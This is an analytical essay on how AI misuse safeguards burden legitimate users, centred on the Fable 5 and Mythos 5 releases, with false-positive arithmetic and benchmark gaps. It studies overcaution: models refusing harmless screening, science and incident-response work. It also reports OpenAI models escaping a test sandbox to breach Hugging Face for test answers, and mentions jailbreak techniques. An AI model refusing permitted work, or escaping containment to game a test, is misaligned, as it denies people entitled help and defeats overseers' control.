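# Who bears the cost when defences against AI misuse burden legitimate users

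## How a defence against misuse puts costs on honest people

AI developers, governments and other organisations use many measures to prevent AI misuse. Developers filter what a chatbot will answer and check the identity of some customers. Websites set puzzles that are hard for software, and universities run AI detectors on student essays. Nearly all of these measures also burden honest people by blocking harmless requests, slowing people down, exposing private data, requiring documents that some people lack, or raising prices. The size of these burdens, and who bears them, depends on how the measure works and how rare misuse is among the things it checks.

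In June 2026 Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic had just released. An automated filter was switching him to an older model, Opus 4.8, at the first message of nearly every session. In one session he had typed only "hello!". Claburn (2026) collected this and similar complaints in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article for the technology news site The Register, including one from a user who wanted help editing a security architect's résumé. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the filters too strict.

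The filter in this story is a safeguard, which here means any measure intended to prevent or limit misuse of an AI system, whether the developer, a government or an outside organisation runs it. Famulare is an honest user, meaning someone who uses a system for a legitimate purpose, whether or not the safeguard identifies it as legitimate. The switch to the older model resulted from a false positive, which occurs when a safeguard treats a legitimate act or person as misuse. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and limit their discussion to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

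Defences against AI misuse can also burden third parties, people who do not use the AI system themselves. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they had been written. Partly in response, the US government's portal for comments on federal rules added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software. A retired nurse who wants to comment on a Medicare rule now has to solve one. Her burden is friction, meaning the time, effort, documents or delay that a check requires of everyone who passes through it.

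Economists use the word incidence for who ends up bearing a cost, as distinct from who is first charged. With card fraud, for example, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, as Anderljung and Hazell describe it, lets a cardholder challenge unauthorised charges above $50. Most of the loss therefore falls first on the financial institution, which gives it a reason to invest in security. But a bank can shift part of the burden to honest cardholders by recovering the money through fees, or by declining more purchases that look unusual to reduce its losses.

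### What honest people lose

Refusal is the most visible loss. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of the 100 harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet and Opus also refused 57 and 71 of the toxin stand-ins, but even these refusals are hard to count as a gain for safety, because screening sequences for danger is itself protective work.

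Honest users often get an answer, but a worse one. This happens with a fallback, the automatic handover of a flagged request to a less capable model, as happened to Famulare. Users also lose time. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters check everything the model reads, including web results, files and stored memory, so a passage the user never typed can trigger them. The user then has to work out what caused the problem, edit, and try again.

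A defence can also cost honest users money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. These are requests that trigger its filters for biology, for distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs) and for work on building frontier language models. The company says that it charges because this disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. If one of these filters wrongly blocks an honest user's request, the user still pays for it, and pays separately for the older model's reply.

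Defences against misuse also burden people whom no filter ever flags. Everyone who uses Fable 5 loses some privacy, because they must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their proprietary test questions because of this rule. Defences can also cause delay, either for all users when a developer holds back a model until its filters are ready, or for one person waiting for approval. Other people are excluded because they lack the document, employer or budget needed to pass a check. Exclusion is usually the worst of these burdens for the person concerned, since trying again does not help.

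A more accurate classifier reduces the burden that errors put on honest people, but not the burden of friction, such as the time people lose to a check. If a check takes ten seconds and a million people go through it, it takes up about 2,800 hours of their time in total, even if it never makes a mistake.

### Why false alarms outnumber catches

Filters make mistakes because the text of a request often does not show whether it is harmful. A criminal might ask "What are the most effective ways to hack this network?", but so might the security staff of the firm that owns the network. Such requests are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) attributes the difficulty to missing context, since the right answer depends on who is asking and why, and the system has neither piece of information. Biology has many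 examples. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Even a filter that handles most of this well will produce many false positives, because honest requests far outnumber misuse. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse. Its classifier, the automated system that sorts requests into allowed and suspect, catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 misuses and about 5,000 honest requests, or about 53 honest requests for each misuse. A flagged request has less than a 2% chance of being misuse.

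In general,

false positives per misuse caught = f × (1 − p) ÷ (t × p)

where p is the base rate (the share of all requests that are misuse), t is the share of misuses that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, dividing by it swamps everything else. Catching every misuse instead of 95% of them only moves the figure from 53 to 50. Cutting the false-positive rate by 85% moves it to about 8, and a cut of that size is realistic: Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports one of about 85% in biology fallbacks. To get down to one false positive per catch, the classifier in the example could afford to flag only about one honest request in 10,500.

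The number of misuses is the shakiest part of any such calculation, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Misuses per million requests | Misuses caught (95%) | Honest requests blocked per catch, at a 0.5% false-positive rate | The same after an 85% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 95 | 53 | 8 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 526 | 79 |

The same thing happens in other settings. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through a hypothetical defence against callers who impersonate someone with AI-generated voice or video. Out of 100,000 interactions, 100 are attacks. The defence stops 90 of them and interrupts 999 legitimate conversations, about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. If attacks are ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of its interventions hit a real attack. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary score for detectors, is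 the same in both cases, so a buyer who looks only at that score would miss the difference. Ho and colleagues point out that people rarely know precisely how common attacks are, and they want developers to publish results for a plausible range of rates.

### What an average hides

When it released Fable 5, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. On Famulare's account, they triggered in nearly every session. Both can be true, and this gap is the main reason to distrust a single false-positive rate.

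If the 5,000 wrongly blocked requests are spread at random across the service's users, hardly anyone notices, because a person who sends 200 requests loses about one. But if biologists send 10,000 of the million requests and all 5,000 errors fall on them, the classifier blocks half their requests and nobody else loses any. The overall false-positive rate is 0.5% in both cases, so a developer who watches only that rate cannot tell them apart.

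Errors do cluster like this, at least in tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained from a written set of rules. It reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, which are at specialist level. A chemist's ordinary working questions are presumably more like the ones in GPQA.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found something similar for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity rather than its text. Probes that rarely blocked harmless requests on one standard benchmark blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. The paper's reference versions did better but still blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests. Some alternative classifiers blocked fewer but let many harmful requests through. These tests show that the problem affects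 people whose legitimate work is close to what the filter is meant to block. They don't estimate how often real users run into it, because the researchers deliberately picked hard cases.

A service can block fewer honest requests by checking only the traffic where misuse is likely. Ho and colleagues recommend checking calls only at high-value decision points, because this raises the base rate of misuse among the calls checked. In the running example, suppose all 100 misuses are in biology, and the service runs its classifier only on those and on biologists' 10,000 honest requests. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, it would block 50 honest requests, about one for every two misuses caught. But classifiers tend to be least accurate on this kind of traffic. At the 26% false-positive rate from the expert chemistry questions, the service would block about 2,600 honest requests, or 27 for each misuse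 caught. That is still fewer than if it checked all traffic, but every honest request it blocked would come from a biologist.

### Weighing misuse against use

Whether 53 blocked requests for each case of misuse caught is too many depends on how valuable the requests are and how harmful the misuse is. Anderljung and Hazell weigh the harm a safeguard prevents against the legitimate use it stops, which they call the misuse-use tradeoff. They estimate it by multiplying two ratios.

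Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses flagged ÷ share of uses flagged) × (average effect on a flagged misuse ÷ average effect on a flagged use)

If the product is above 1, the safeguard prevents more harm than it destroys value. (One sentence in the paper defines targetedness the other way up, with use on top. The equation is the version that fits the rest of the argument, in which a higher ratio makes the case for a safeguard stronger.)

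With the numbers from before, there is one misuse for every 10,000 honest requests. The classifier flags 95% of misuses and 0.5% of honest requests, a ratio of 190. If we assume for now that a block prevents all the harm of a misuse and destroys all the value of an honest request, the product is 0.019 times the harm of an average misuse divided by the value of an average honest request. It passes 1 when a misuse does at least 53 times as much harm as an honest request does good. This is the same 53 as before, because each misuse caught must make up for 53 honest requests blocked. After the 85% cut in false positives, the threshold falls to 8.

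So if a blocked honest request costs its sender a dollar, the average misuse has to do at least $53 of damage for the filter to be worth having. A filter against clumsy marketing spam might well fail that test. A filter against biological weapons can pass it even if nearly every attempt would fail, because a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars of damage is an expected loss of $1,000 per attempt. For the worst harms, a safeguard can therefore be worth having even when almost everything it blocks is innocent.

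A block doesn't necessarily remove all the value for honest users or stop all misuse. If an honest user falls back to an older model and loses only a quarter of the value, the threshold drops from 53 to 13. If half of the would-be misusers also get what they want elsewhere, it rises back to 26. Misusers may also be able to bypass the defence itself, as with early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator whose safety filter users could disable by removing a few lines of code.

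The formula uses averages over all uses and misuses, but a safeguard affects only the ones it flags. If the biology questions it blocks are worth ten times as much as a typical request, the real threshold is ten times higher than the formula gives. The misuses it catches may also be milder than average, since Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Both corrections weaken the case for the safeguard, but nobody can tell from the published figures how large they are.

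Developers can make a defence more targeted without changing the classifier. A rule that acts early, by limiting what a model may say at all, tends to be blunt. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a ban on any text about violence, which also stops people from analysing or writing violent fiction. If the developer or the police act later, they can use more facts, such as what someone did with the output. Looking at an account's behaviour over many requests also provides more facts. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting what a model can do is most justified when the harm is very large, later measures would not be enough, and the restriction can be narrow.

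Honest users also benefit from defences against misuse. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it. Spam filters sometimes catch genuine messages, but hardly anyone would turn them off. The misuse that AI safeguards target is also real. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarises five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A crude filter can also allow a model to be released sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months.

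Spam filtering is an easy case partly because its burdens and benefits fall on the same people, in roughly the same proportion. The biology filter makes everyone a little safer from a pandemic and lets most users have a strong model early, but biologists lose much of their use of the model. The formula adds up all users before it compares anything, so it gives the same product for both patterns. It would also give the same product whether 5,000 people lost one request each or a hundred biologists lost fifty each, though the biologists may have to stop using the tool for their work.

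Money affects which honest users a safeguard blocks. In computer security, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that tight limits on access can widen existing gaps, because well-funded organisations get AI-driven defences while defenders with fewer resources and less expertise stay vulnerable. An analyst can account for this with distributional weights, which give a dollar of cost more weight when it falls on a poorer person, but only after finding out whom the safeguard blocks.

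## One model released with two levels of safeguards: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the model that kept switching Famulare to an older one, went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with some of the safeguards lifted. The two share their weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do, so any real difference in what they deliver comes from the safeguards. The pair is useful for measuring the effect of those safeguards, because outsiders rarely get to compare a heavily safeguarded model with a lightly safeguarded copy.

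In April Anthropic had given the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, saying that no existing safeguards were strong enough for a wider release. Axios reports in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that a public version followed less than three months later. New, deliberately strict safeguards made that release possible.

### How the split works

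Fable 5's classifiers check requests and the model's replies. At launch, they looked for content related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model at the time, answered flagged requests instead. Flagged requests sent through the API, the interface for software developers, got no answer unless the developer had turned on this fallback.

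Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a fallback happened, but the notice was easy to miss. Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing.

An honest user loses much less when a request falls back to Opus 4.8 than when it is refused, because Opus 4.8 is a strong model. It also lacks the abilities that worry Anthropic most. But the classifiers often flag harmless requests, and many of these false positives are deliberate.

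Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why. Requests about computer security range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous, dual-use ones in the middle, such as a request to find the security flaws in some code. The classifiers block the harmful requests, the ambiguous ones, and a further band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.

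The margin lets fewer dangerous requests through, because classifiers are unreliable near the line and the margin moves that line further into harmless territory. It also limits the harm from jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour was in the margin, the person who found the trick gains nothing dangerous.

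Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. When the classifier blocks a user, it is therefore often working as Anthropic intended, and the user gets a worse answer so that someone else's jailbreak is less likely to work.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure that this was enough. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into the body. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this without any training for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

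### What changed after the launch

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models because of a US export-control order. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, so the first change after the launch made things worse for honest users.

The reason was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The new classifier blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and two from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Programmers therefore lost some use of Fable 5 to block something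 an attacker could easily get elsewhere. The change probably did gain the government's confidence, since Anthropic developed it with officials while the export controls were still in force.

The next change, in August, loosened the safeguards instead, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from so that they described harmless uses in detail. It asked outside and internal experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help health professionals with more of their clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

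The size of this cut suggests who had been affected. The update allowed health, clinical and educational questions but left professional research blocked. If all biology fallbacks fell by 85%, then roughly 85 of every 100 had come from people such as patients and students, and at most 15 from professional research. This estimate may understate researchers' share for two reasons. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, applies the 85% only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that is right, total biology fallbacks may have fallen by less. Biologists who found in June that Fable 5 was useless for their work had also probably stopped asking it questions, so fallbacks would undercount them.

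Still, I expect most of the people affected at launch lost fairly little, since they got a somewhat worse answer to an occasional health question. The August update mostly helped them and did much less for people who ask about molecular design all day.

Fable 5.1 followed around the start of September, and its cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per Claude Code session. Part of the drop came from a rule change rather than a more accurate classifier, because Anthropic now let the public model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A request to find a flaw in code counted as ambiguous in June and acceptable in September, so whether blocking it was a false positive depends on which rule one applies. Anthropic measured the drop against the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which presumably included the stricter classifier from the end of June,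 so some of the drop may only reverse what that classifier had added.

For both reasons, nobody can calculate today's rate by applying the two cuts to the launch figure of under 5% of sessions. That would also require knowing how many of the original fallbacks were about biology and how many about security.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave no sign when it acted. It targeted people building frontier language models, and Anthropic disclosed it in the 319-page system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which covers work on pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest round of training), distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design.

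Anthropic was worried that recent models can speed up their own development. Fable 5 still answered requests about AI development, whereas a biology question would have gone to another model, but Anthropic made those answers less useful. It listed three ways of doing this: changing the prompt, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction (a steering vector), and retraining a small part of the model.

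The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a few organisations would bear a heavy burden. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have degraded at least 30% of their requests. They were probably much heavier users than average, but even at ten times the average traffic, the share would have been at least 3%.

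A hidden limit also does more harm to honest users than a visible one does. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. If an answer about a training pipeline is quietly made worse, the user may spend days looking for the mistake in their own work. They can't report a false positive they don't know about, so the developer doesn't get the complaints it needs to correct its classifier. The doubt also extends well beyond the 0.03%, because every machine-learning engineer who gets a poor answer now has to wonder whether the model was deliberately limited.

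Secrecy presumably made the safeguard harder to evade, because a person who can see which prompts get blocked can keep adjusting them until one works. But this argument applies equally to biological weapons, where the possible harm is far greater and Anthropic chose to show the block.

Anthropic dropped the hidden version after what Willison calls "widespread outrage from the research community". It still filters work on building frontier models, but openly, so honest developers of language models can at least see what they are losing.

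### What the two models measure

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so their scores on a test should differ only because of the safeguards and chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of autonomous coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable ran with its normal safeguards on, and Opus 4.8 completed the tasks on which the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Anthropic says that interventions like these probably lowered Fable's results.

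A little algebra shows what the gap of 5.1 points implies.

gap = s × (m − o)

Here s is the share of tasks on which the safeguards intervened, m is Mythos's success rate on those tasks, and o is the success rate of Opus 4.8, the older model that took them over. If Mythos does as well on these tasks as on the rest, about 61%, and Opus 4.8 solves none, the safeguards intervened on about 8% of all tasks. If Opus 4.8 solves half as many as Mythos would, the share is about 17%. Leaving chance aside, the safeguards intervened on at least 5.1% of the tasks in this general coding test, and probably on more, since a share that low would require Mythos to solve every one of these tasks and Opus 4.8 none.

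Independent testers measured the performance lost to the June safeguards in another way. They scored Fable 5 once with its fallbacks and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, did this for its whole index and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows these results alongside the comparisons between Fable and Mythos.

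| Model and test | Higher score | Lower score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (general work) | 75.14%, with fallback answers | 74.92%, refusals count as failures | 0.2 |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18%, with fallback answers | 55.56%, refusals count as failures | 37.6 |
| Version 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 60.9%, Mythos | 55.8%, Fable | 5.1 |
| Version 5.2, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 75.3%, Mythos | 74.6%, Fable | 0.7 |

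The first two rows describe the same model in the same month. Somebody who uses it for general office work loses almost nothing, but somebody who asks graduate-level science questions through the API with the fallback off loses about four correct answers in ten. On those questions, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Vals AI also found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions.

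These tests are a poor guide to how often everyday users meet a fallback, because they consist of hard, technical tasks that are rare in most people's sessions. But the scores also leave out much of the burden of a fallback in real use, such as the time spent working out what went wrong or the charge for a blocked request. The tests also don't vary the person asking, so they can't show whether a doctor who writes in Hindi meets more fallbacks than one who writes in English.

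Results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, give some idea of how much worse the replacement is. Fable 5's safeguards diverted about 35% of the tasks to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those Opus 4.8 took over. The second rate is lower by just under a quarter, close to the figure assumed for a fallback in the previous section's example. This is only a rough guide, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

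The loss also changes with every release. By August, biology requests were falling back to the newer Opus 5, which scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, against 24.7% for Fable 5 with its safeguards on. A scientist diverted to Opus 5 therefore lost nothing measurable on that test. Then Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, but biology requests still went to Opus 5, which had solved a little over half as many tasks. A safeguard can therefore burden honest users more without any change to its classifier, because the model it withholds has improved.

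For the newest version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for both models on only one test, Terminal-Bench-Science, where the gap is 0.7 points (see table). This doesn't show that the gap has narrowed from 5.1 points, because that figure comes from a different test. Anthropic attributes the 0.7 points to tasks on which the safeguards intervene, but a gap that small could easily be chance. When Anthropic ran the same science test for version 5.1, each model's score had a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points.

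More importantly, the comparison leaves out the work that the safeguards restrict most. On two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, Anthropic gives a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. (OpenAI seems to divide its models in a similar way, since its entry on one of the cybersecurity tests is a separate model called GPT-6 Cyber.) The published scores show that the safeguards reduce performance very little on most kinds of work, but they don't measure what a protein designer loses by having Fable instead of Mythos.

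### Biologists, drug developers and patients

Anthropic presented Fable 5 as a leap for science. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the company promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery and faced a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that it rerouted questions about biology and chemistry. At the launch, Anthropic said its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of the drug design process about tenfold and had found strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. Biologists outside Anthropic who used Fable 5 that day had most questions in their field answered by Opus 4.8 instead. Fable 5 had the same price per token (the unit of text by which Anthropic bills) as Mythos 5, with no discount for the restrictions.

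The main remedy is vetted access, meaning looser safeguards for users who prove their identity and purpose. Anthropic said in June that some biomedical researchers and companies could join such a programme in the coming weeks. By 27 August, eleven weeks after the launch, it had enrolled its first participants and was still restricting everyone else in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. In the same announcement, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. Principal investigators at universities and non-profit institutes could register and then add their labs. The subscriptions make Claude cheaper for academic biologists but don't unlock Fable for their research, and scientists at small biotech firms don't qualify.

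Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives research and development professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with biology safeguards designed for their work. The other safeguards stay in place. Security workers have a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic developed the life sciences access to Mythos with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was talking to the government about access for foreign partners. By the release of version 5.2 in November, Anthropic was inviting life sciences researchers to apply, though its page for the model doesn't list which countries qualify.

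Passing the check may matter more than getting the best model. On Anthropic's test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, so a vetted biologist with Opus would lose little on that task. An unvetted one gets Opus with its ordinary safeguards, and Anthropic gives no score for that. If this holds for other biological work, the important divide is between people inside and outside the programme. A large drug company with a compliance department can probably get in, but it will be harder for a student between labs or a researcher in a country that the US government hasn't cleared.

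If the safeguards slow research down, they also harm patients, most of whom will never use Claude or hear of the classifier. A count of fallbacks does not measure this harm, and its size is very uncertain. Suppose the design step for a new drug takes a year without the model and about five weeks with it. A team without the model then brings the drug to patients up to eleven months later. That is the upper end, because Anthropic claims the tenfold speed-up only for parts of the process, and the blocked team still has an older model. Laboratory work and clinical trials take years whichever model designed the molecule. But even a month's delay can matter a great deal to people with a fatal disease.

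### Thirty days of stored prompts

The classifiers assess requests as they arrive, but some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one works. The 30-day retention rule is meant to catch such misuse.

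The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The new burden fell on organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which the company doesn't store their data after processing it. To use Fable 5 they had to give that up, at least for the part of their systems where the model ran. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic by default lets none of its staff read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open them in specific circumstances, such as when an automated system flags one, and Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days, unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

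The main difficulty for many regulated firms was that another company held the data at all. When a bank lets a new company hold its data, it has to notify its customers and update its contracts. Some material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, comes with strict rules about who may see it.

The remedy is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays for the cloud storage and for the staff who review the warnings, so it takes on part of the cost of watching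 for misuse in return for privacy.

This change looks like a real improvement, and it also illustrates whose burdens get removed. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes it as a retreat after pushback from enterprises and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Firms of that size have lawyers who can object and a rival supplier they can switch to. A therapist who writes up notes on a consumer plan has neither, and Anthropic still keeps those notes for at least 30 days.

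Even the large firms didn't get the full remedy immediately. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the rules after the release of version 5.2, still sets 30-day data retention as the default and describes a phased introduction of the new system. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal work, though Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw this option.

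### Was the alternative worse?

Anthropic defends the strict launch by arguing that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The claim about delay holds up fairly well. The August update came 59 days after the launch, so Anthropic's estimate of "weeks or months" was accurate. If Anthropic had waited, people who don't work in biology would have gone without Fable 5 for those two months, or about 40 days excluding the suspension. Biologists would have gained nothing from the wait, because they would have used Opus 4.8 in the meantime, which is what they mostly got anyway. Compared with a later release, the broad filter burdened them only with false alarms and, where it applied, the charge for blocked requests.

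Instead of delaying the release for everyone, Anthropic could have had a vetting programme ready for biologists on the first day, as it did for cyber defenders, who had been using Mythos Preview since April. In the month before the launch, it also moved enough staff to double the team working on cybersecurity safeguards. For biology, it launched with a filter that blocked nearly everything and promised access later. Anthropic may have had good reason to put cybersecurity first, since more attackers can use a software exploit than can grow a virus. Still, biologists waited partly because of the order in which Anthropic did the work. The company also had a financial interest in launching early.

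The argument from catastrophe is harder to test. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help beyond what they could find elsewhere, and Gounder describes five cases of attempted misuse. Both are good reasons to have a biology safeguard, but they justify the broad filter used at launch only if it caught something that a narrower one would have missed.

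As a rough calculation, suppose that between June and August the broad filter caused a million fallbacks that the August version would have avoided, and that each cost the user a dollar. (Both numbers are invented, because Anthropic's announcements give rates but no totals.) The extra strictness was worth that million dollars if it lowered the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand, or of a trillion-dollar pandemic by one in a million. I think it's quite plausible that the broad filter was worth it for two months, given how little anyone knew about the model at first, but it's less clear that it would have been for two years.

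The calculation does much less to justify the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June. In the company's own tests, the behaviour it blocked was routine defensive work that weaker models could already do. The classifier therefore barely reduced the chance of disaster, but it interrupted programmers more often.

Professional biology is the hardest case because the safeguard blocks the most valuable legitimate uses along with the most dangerous misuse. Anthropic may well be right to keep virology and molecular design away from anonymous users, but this makes the verification programme the part of the design that matters most to biologists. The safeguard burdens legitimate labs for every week they wait to be admitted, and fallback rates don't measure that delay.

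## Security workers blocked by cyber safeguards

Like the biologists whom Fable 5 turned away, people who defend computer networks do ordinary work that often looks like the misuse the safeguards are meant to stop. They also often have less time to wait for approval. A laboratory can usually wait a few weeks, but a company with an intruder in its systems needs help the same day.

### The Hugging Face breach

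Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI agent attacked its systems from 9 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company's own monitoring detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that separates real warnings from noise.

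To find out what the agent had done, the responders had to go through a log of more than 17,000 of its actions, most of which had failed and some of which were decoys. They gave the log to AI agents, which at first ran on commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing large amounts of the attacker's real commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's controls.

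On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing. To see their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and left off the classifiers that screen requests in its public products. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The people investigating the attack were still subject to Anthropic's safeguards.

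The refusals probably did Hugging Face fairly little harm. The company says that with GLM-5.2 it did in hours what would usually take days. That comparison is with work done without AI, so it doesn't show whether Fable would have been faster still. The responders lost time on blocked requests and on switching models, but the refusals didn't delay detection, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that they let the intruder do more damage. Running the model in-house also had the advantage that no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

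Few companies are as well prepared to switch to a model they run themselves as Hugging Face, whose business is open models. It had the hardware, and staff who knew which model to try next. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader asked what smaller organisations should do if they can't afford a large server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four Sparks, Nvidia's desktop AI computers. These may be cheap for a software company, but a hospital is unlikely to have four of them on hand when it discovers a break-in. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but this doesn't help organisations that haven't prepared.

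### Why a request doesn't show who is asking

The policy institute CEPA quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger as saying that "the first steps of either exploiting or defending a network look exactly the same." A defender has to discuss the attacker's tools to stop them.

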